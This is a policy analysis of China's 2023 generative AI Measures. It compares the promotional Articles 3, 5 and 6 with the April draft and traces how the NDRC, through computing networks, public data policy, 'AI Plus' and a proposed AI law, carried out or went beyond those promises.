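The 2025 standard loosens some requirements of its predecessor, TC260-003, and tightens others. TC260-003 required a provider that built on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. It also required providers to act against users who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard omits the first rule and lets providers set the number of attempts. It adds checks for hidden backdoors and requirements for models that run on a user's own device. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown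 University, includes a note expressing doubt about how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Filings and enforcement

The filing system has not kept companies out of the market. Companies completed filings for 64 services in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, 497 more than at the end of 2025. Local CAC offices had also registered 955 applications that run on models already filed. These figures exclude applicants who failed or gave up, so they do not measure how hard the tests are to pass.

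Singer and Sheehan suggest that the authorities could accept lighter rules partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not spread as a viral post would. But in July 2026 the CAC announced that, in the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Rules on AI companions took effect the same month, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, the same ceiling that the CAC had removed from its draft three years earlier.

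## The clauses promoting the industry and the NDRC's part in carrying them out

Articles 3, 5 and 6 of the Measures offer support, including shared computing power and public data for training models, and place no duties on companies. Several of these subjects fell within the NDRC's work in 2023, so if the NDRC influenced the text, it most likely did so in these articles.

### What the three articles promise

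The table summarizes each promise in the Chinese text of the Measures and compares it with the April draft, using Han Kun's redline. The articles do not name any departments, so the last column lists those whose work in 2023 was closest to each promise.

| Article | Promise in the Measures | In the April draft? | Closest departments in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Give equal weight to development and security; encourage generative AI; supervise it tolerantly and prudently, by category and grade | No | All the supervising departments |
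| 5 | Encourage new uses in every industry and field, wholesome content and an "application ecosystem" | Partly: wider use of basic technology | Industry ministry and other sector ministries |
| 5 | Support companies, universities, cultural bodies and others in working together on technology, data, applications and risk | No | Science ministry |
| 6 | Encourage home-grown algorithms, frameworks, chips and software platforms | Yes, but without chips or platforms | Science and industry ministries |
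| 6 | Cooperate with other countries on equal terms and help write international rules | Cooperation only | Science ministry, for research |
| 6 | Promote AI infrastructure and public platforms for training data | No | NDRC, then the National Data Administration |
| 6 | Share computing power and use it more efficiently | No | NDRC, then the National Data Administration; industry ministry |
| 6 | Open public data in an orderly way, by category and grade, and expand public training data | No | CAC's Party office and NDRC, then the National Data Administration |
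| 6 | Encourage the use of safe and trustworthy chips, software, tools, computing power and data | Yes, but without chips | Industry ministry and CAC |

The April draft had a promotional clause, Article 3, under which the state supported home-grown basic technology, its wider use and international cooperation, and encouraged people to "give priority to" trusted software, tools, computing and data. Article 6 of the final measures keeps most of this and adds chips, but it drops the word "priority", which slightly weakens the preference for trusted suppliers.

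Most of the new material concerns resources that developers lacked. One of the main additions is the sharing of computing power (算力), which some English versions of the Measures mistranslate as "algorithm". The China Project explained in July 2023 that American export controls had made advanced processors scarce, and that sharing would get more use out of those already in China. Open datasets would ease a shortage of Chinese-language material online and help developers meet the Measures' requirement that training data come from lawful sources.

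Article 3 promises supervision by category and grade, which means stricter rules for riskier systems and lighter ones for the rest. The China Project traced the idea to local AI legislation in Shenzhen. Graded supervision is the only promise followed up elsewhere in the Measures. Article 16 directs the national authorities to write graded rules or guidelines but sets no date.

### Promises without a deadline or a budget

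The main verbs in Articles 5 and 6 are "encourage", "support" and "promote", and most of the sentences have no subject. Neither article sets a deadline, provides money or makes a department responsible. If a city refused to give a developer its traffic data, the developer could not show that the city had broken any duty in Article 6. The penalties in Article 21 apply only to providers.

Article 3 commits the state to "effective measures" to encourage innovation. The same phrase describes what providers must do about accuracy. Inspectors can check on a provider and order it to correct a fault, but the Measures contain no way of checking on the state.

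Chinese officials can write much firmer promises than these. A July 2024 plan for greener data centres set targets for the end of 2025, including an average of at least 60 per cent of server space in use. It generally ruled out new clusters and large data centres in cities where existing centres, after a year of operation, were less than half full. It also named the NDRC, the industry ministry, the energy administration and the data administration as responsible for where data centres went.

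Angela Zhang argues that the Measures as a whole matter as a signal, and the weaker clauses could still matter in the same way. A local official who had seen only the April draft might reasonably have kept away from generative AI. With Article 5, that official could cite the Measures in favour of trying it.

Evidence that anyone acted on the clauses is harder to find. Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, published a draft computing plan in September 2025 with yearly targets for the number of large models filed with the CAC's Party office: 7 in 2025, 10 in 2026 and 16 in 2027. The city was using filings, which the Measures require, to measure industrial success. But the draft's introduction attributes the plan to the national computing network and the "AI Plus" campaign, which both have policies separate from the Measures.

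### The NDRC's remit over computing power and data

When the government promised in Article 6 of the July 2023 Measures to share computing power, the NDRC had long been organising its supply. A 2021 plan for national computing hubs, which carried out a 2020 NDRC document, aimed among other things to link data centres into a single system and prevent a rush of uncoordinated building. In early 2022 the NDRC and other departments approved hubs in eight areas and planned ten clusters of data centres, as China Telecom's cloud business reported at the time. The areas ranged from Beijing and the Yangtze delta to Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. This "east data, west computing" project sends work from the crowded east to data centres in western regions with more renewable energy.

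The NDRC's hold on data policy was newer, and came with the National Data Administration. The new body had the rank of a deputy ministry, according to Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023). Under the March 2023 plan for reforming Party and state bodies, it took over two sets of duties:

- From the CAC's Party office: planning for a "Digital China", smart cities, the use and sharing of important national information resources, and links between the data systems of different departments.
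- From the NDRC itself: the digital economy, the national big data strategy, the basic rules for data as an economic resource, and the layout of digital infrastructure.

The reform transferred power over the supply and sharing of data from the CAC's side of government to the NDRC's, but it did not change the CAC's control of online content. The CAC published the April draft under its own name a month later, so the reform did not lead it to add the NDRC to the draft. The new administration opened in October 2023, three months after the seven agencies signed the Measures.

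Other promises belonged to the science and industry ministries. The reform plan left the science ministry in charge of basic research, cooperation between companies and universities, and international scientific cooperation. The industry ministry's new role in planning high-tech industries gave it a strong claim to responsibility for chips and for uses of AI in manufacturing. The NDRC was most closely connected with the promises on infrastructure, computing power and public data, which were all added in the final text.

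### Computing networks since late 2023

The first national computing plan after the Measures came from the industry ministry in October. It aimed for more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, with 35 per cent of it suited to AI. (One exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second.) *Green Plan to Boost Computing Power* (Zhong, 2023) reported that China had 197 exaflops at the end of June 2023. CSET's translation, *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, lists the industry ministry first and the CAC's Party office second among the bodies that wrote the plan, so the internet regulator was helping to expand the industry too.

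In December the NDRC, the data administration and three other bodies issued a plan for a national computing network. The eight hubs were to supply more than 60 per cent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reports that the computing centres were to get at least 80 per cent of their electricity from green energy. A data administration official told Huanqiu that the NDRC, the data administration and the industry ministry would coordinate the work, together with the CAC's Party office and the energy administration.

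These plans would almost certainly have appeared even without the Measures. Work on the hubs had already begun, and the opening of the October plan's Chinese text says the plan is meant to support the digital economy and does not mention generative AI rules. A later plan for linking computing resources sets targets of shared standards by 2026 and a basic nationwide connection of public computing power by 2028. It lists the October and December plans among the policies it carries out and does not mention the Measures.

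At a briefing on 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that computing capacity for AI had reached 2.8 times its level of a year earlier. He also cited an outside estimate that the computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) reported that the first Chinese-made cluster of 100,000 AI processors was in use.

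Much of the NDRC's work here is restraint. Jiang warned against everyone rushing to build at once and called for coordinated planning. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) reported a promise at the same briefing to waste fewer resources. The NDRC has considerable influence over AI companies because it decides where data centres may go, but this differs from the CAC's power to review what their chatbots produce.

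The NDRC also isn't the only source of money. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a 60 billion yuan national AI fund that the industry and finance ministries set up in January 2025, mainly for chips and computing infrastructure, and 500 billion yuan of state-backed financing in late 2025, mostly for technology projects and urban renewal. According to a Caixin headline, the state had placed 800 billion yuan through such instruments by the end of October 2026, with the digital economy and AI among the priorities. Neither of the two larger sums was for AI alone.

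Local governments can also lower their targets before a plan is final. Chongqing's draft aimed for 110,000 petaflops (110 exaflops) of AI computing power by 2027 and the use of AI in 200 settings. The final plan, issued in June 2026, cut these targets to 100,000 petaflops and 100 settings.

### From open data to paid data

Public data policy also began before the Measures and later moved away from part of Article 6. In 2020, the State Council named data a "factor of production", like land and labour. Rules from 2022 separated ownership of data from the rights to process it and to sell products made from it, so that companies could earn money from public data without owning it. In Article 6, the government then promised to open public data "in an orderly way".

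A national policy of September 2024 put more emphasis on the economic value of public data. Jernite and colleagues explain that it let specialised organisations manage and sell public datasets under state supervision. Rules in early 2025 required institutions to work out a fair fee for commercial use, while use for the public benefit stayed free. A national register of public data began trial operation on 1 March 2025, and local governments decide which data to share first. Article 6 calls for "opening" public data but does not promise that it will be free.

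Other parts of the data programme will take years. CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* translates a plan by three ministries for a single catalogue of public, corporate and personal data by 2029. Work on the catalogue is not due to start until 2027, and CSET notes that the document does not identify who will carry it out. Work on training data for industry has moved faster. The government invited comments on a draft plan from 15 to 22 April 2026 and issued the final version on 8 June, according to CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026). It describes a lack of data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for robots and other systems that work in the physical world.

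The data regulator's plan for 2026 covers both the national computing network and better datasets for AI (Cheng, *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network*, 2026). In July 2026, the NDRC was still promising to speed up the opening and sharing of data, three years after Article 6 included the same commitment (China Daily, *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development*, 2026).

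### "AI Plus" and the economic plan

Article 5 calls for new uses of generative AI in every industry, and the State Council followed it with a much larger plan, "AI Plus", on 26 August 2025. The plan covers technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

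The NDRC presented its roadmap for the plan three days later. Zhu reports in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action* that an official promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and stop companies from copying one another. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported from the same briefing that the NDRC would continue to issue vouchers that help pay for computing power, set up bases for testing AI in important industries and speed up industry standards. The vouchers are more useful to a small developer than anything in Article 6 because they reduce its computing costs.

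By November 2026 the NDRC was describing the programme in more detail. Its officials wanted AI to take on dangerous or dirty work first, such as mining and disaster relief, Yicai reported. Testing bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine would pool computing power, models and data to work on problems that many companies shared. Articles 5 and 6 had encouraged similar work in general terms, but the programme specified industries and had an agency to organise it.

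The NDRC promotes the industry mainly through economic planning. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, followed by one on spreading digital and AI technology through the economy. Jernite and colleagues point out that the plan binds government bodies across the country, and that central funds must go first to its major tasks. A promise in the plan is therefore more likely to receive money than the same promise in the Measures.

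The CAC has also continued to promote the industry. It encouraged innovation in its 2025 draft on AI companions, and in May 2026 it published an opinion on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In that opinion it encouraged the use of agents in research, industry, health and government services.

### Cooperation abroad and an AI law

In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan on international AI cooperation during a conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Its eight initiatives, listed in English in Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), include initiatives on data, affordable computing power, open-source software, training and safety. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a work programme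 for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded the same day.

The plan addresses the same subjects as Article 6's sentence on foreign cooperation and international rules. It also offers computing services to developing countries and proposes secure channels for moving data across borders. The Chinese text that Yicai published contains no budget or deadlines and does not mention the Measures. The NDRC already worked on the Belt and Road Initiative, so leading an overseas programme was not new to it.

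Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article with aims similar to those of Article 6. Under it, the state supports AI research and the building of training-data resources and computing power. The new article also calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring but, unlike Article 6, does not mention chips, shared computing power or the opening of public data. As part of a national law, it ranks above the Measures, but like them it sets no budgets or deadlines.

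The NDRC has begun to call publicly for a broader AI law. On 7 July 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its high-tech department, listed faster AI legislation among five lines of work for 2026 to 2030, along with protection against deepfakes and privacy leaks, Yicai reported. On 31 July Jiang repeated the call for a law. On 3 November Wang promised faster work on a comprehensive law and on legislation to secure data, computing power and algorithms, according to Caixin. The laws on data, computing power and algorithms could turn some of Article 6's promises into duties for particular departments.
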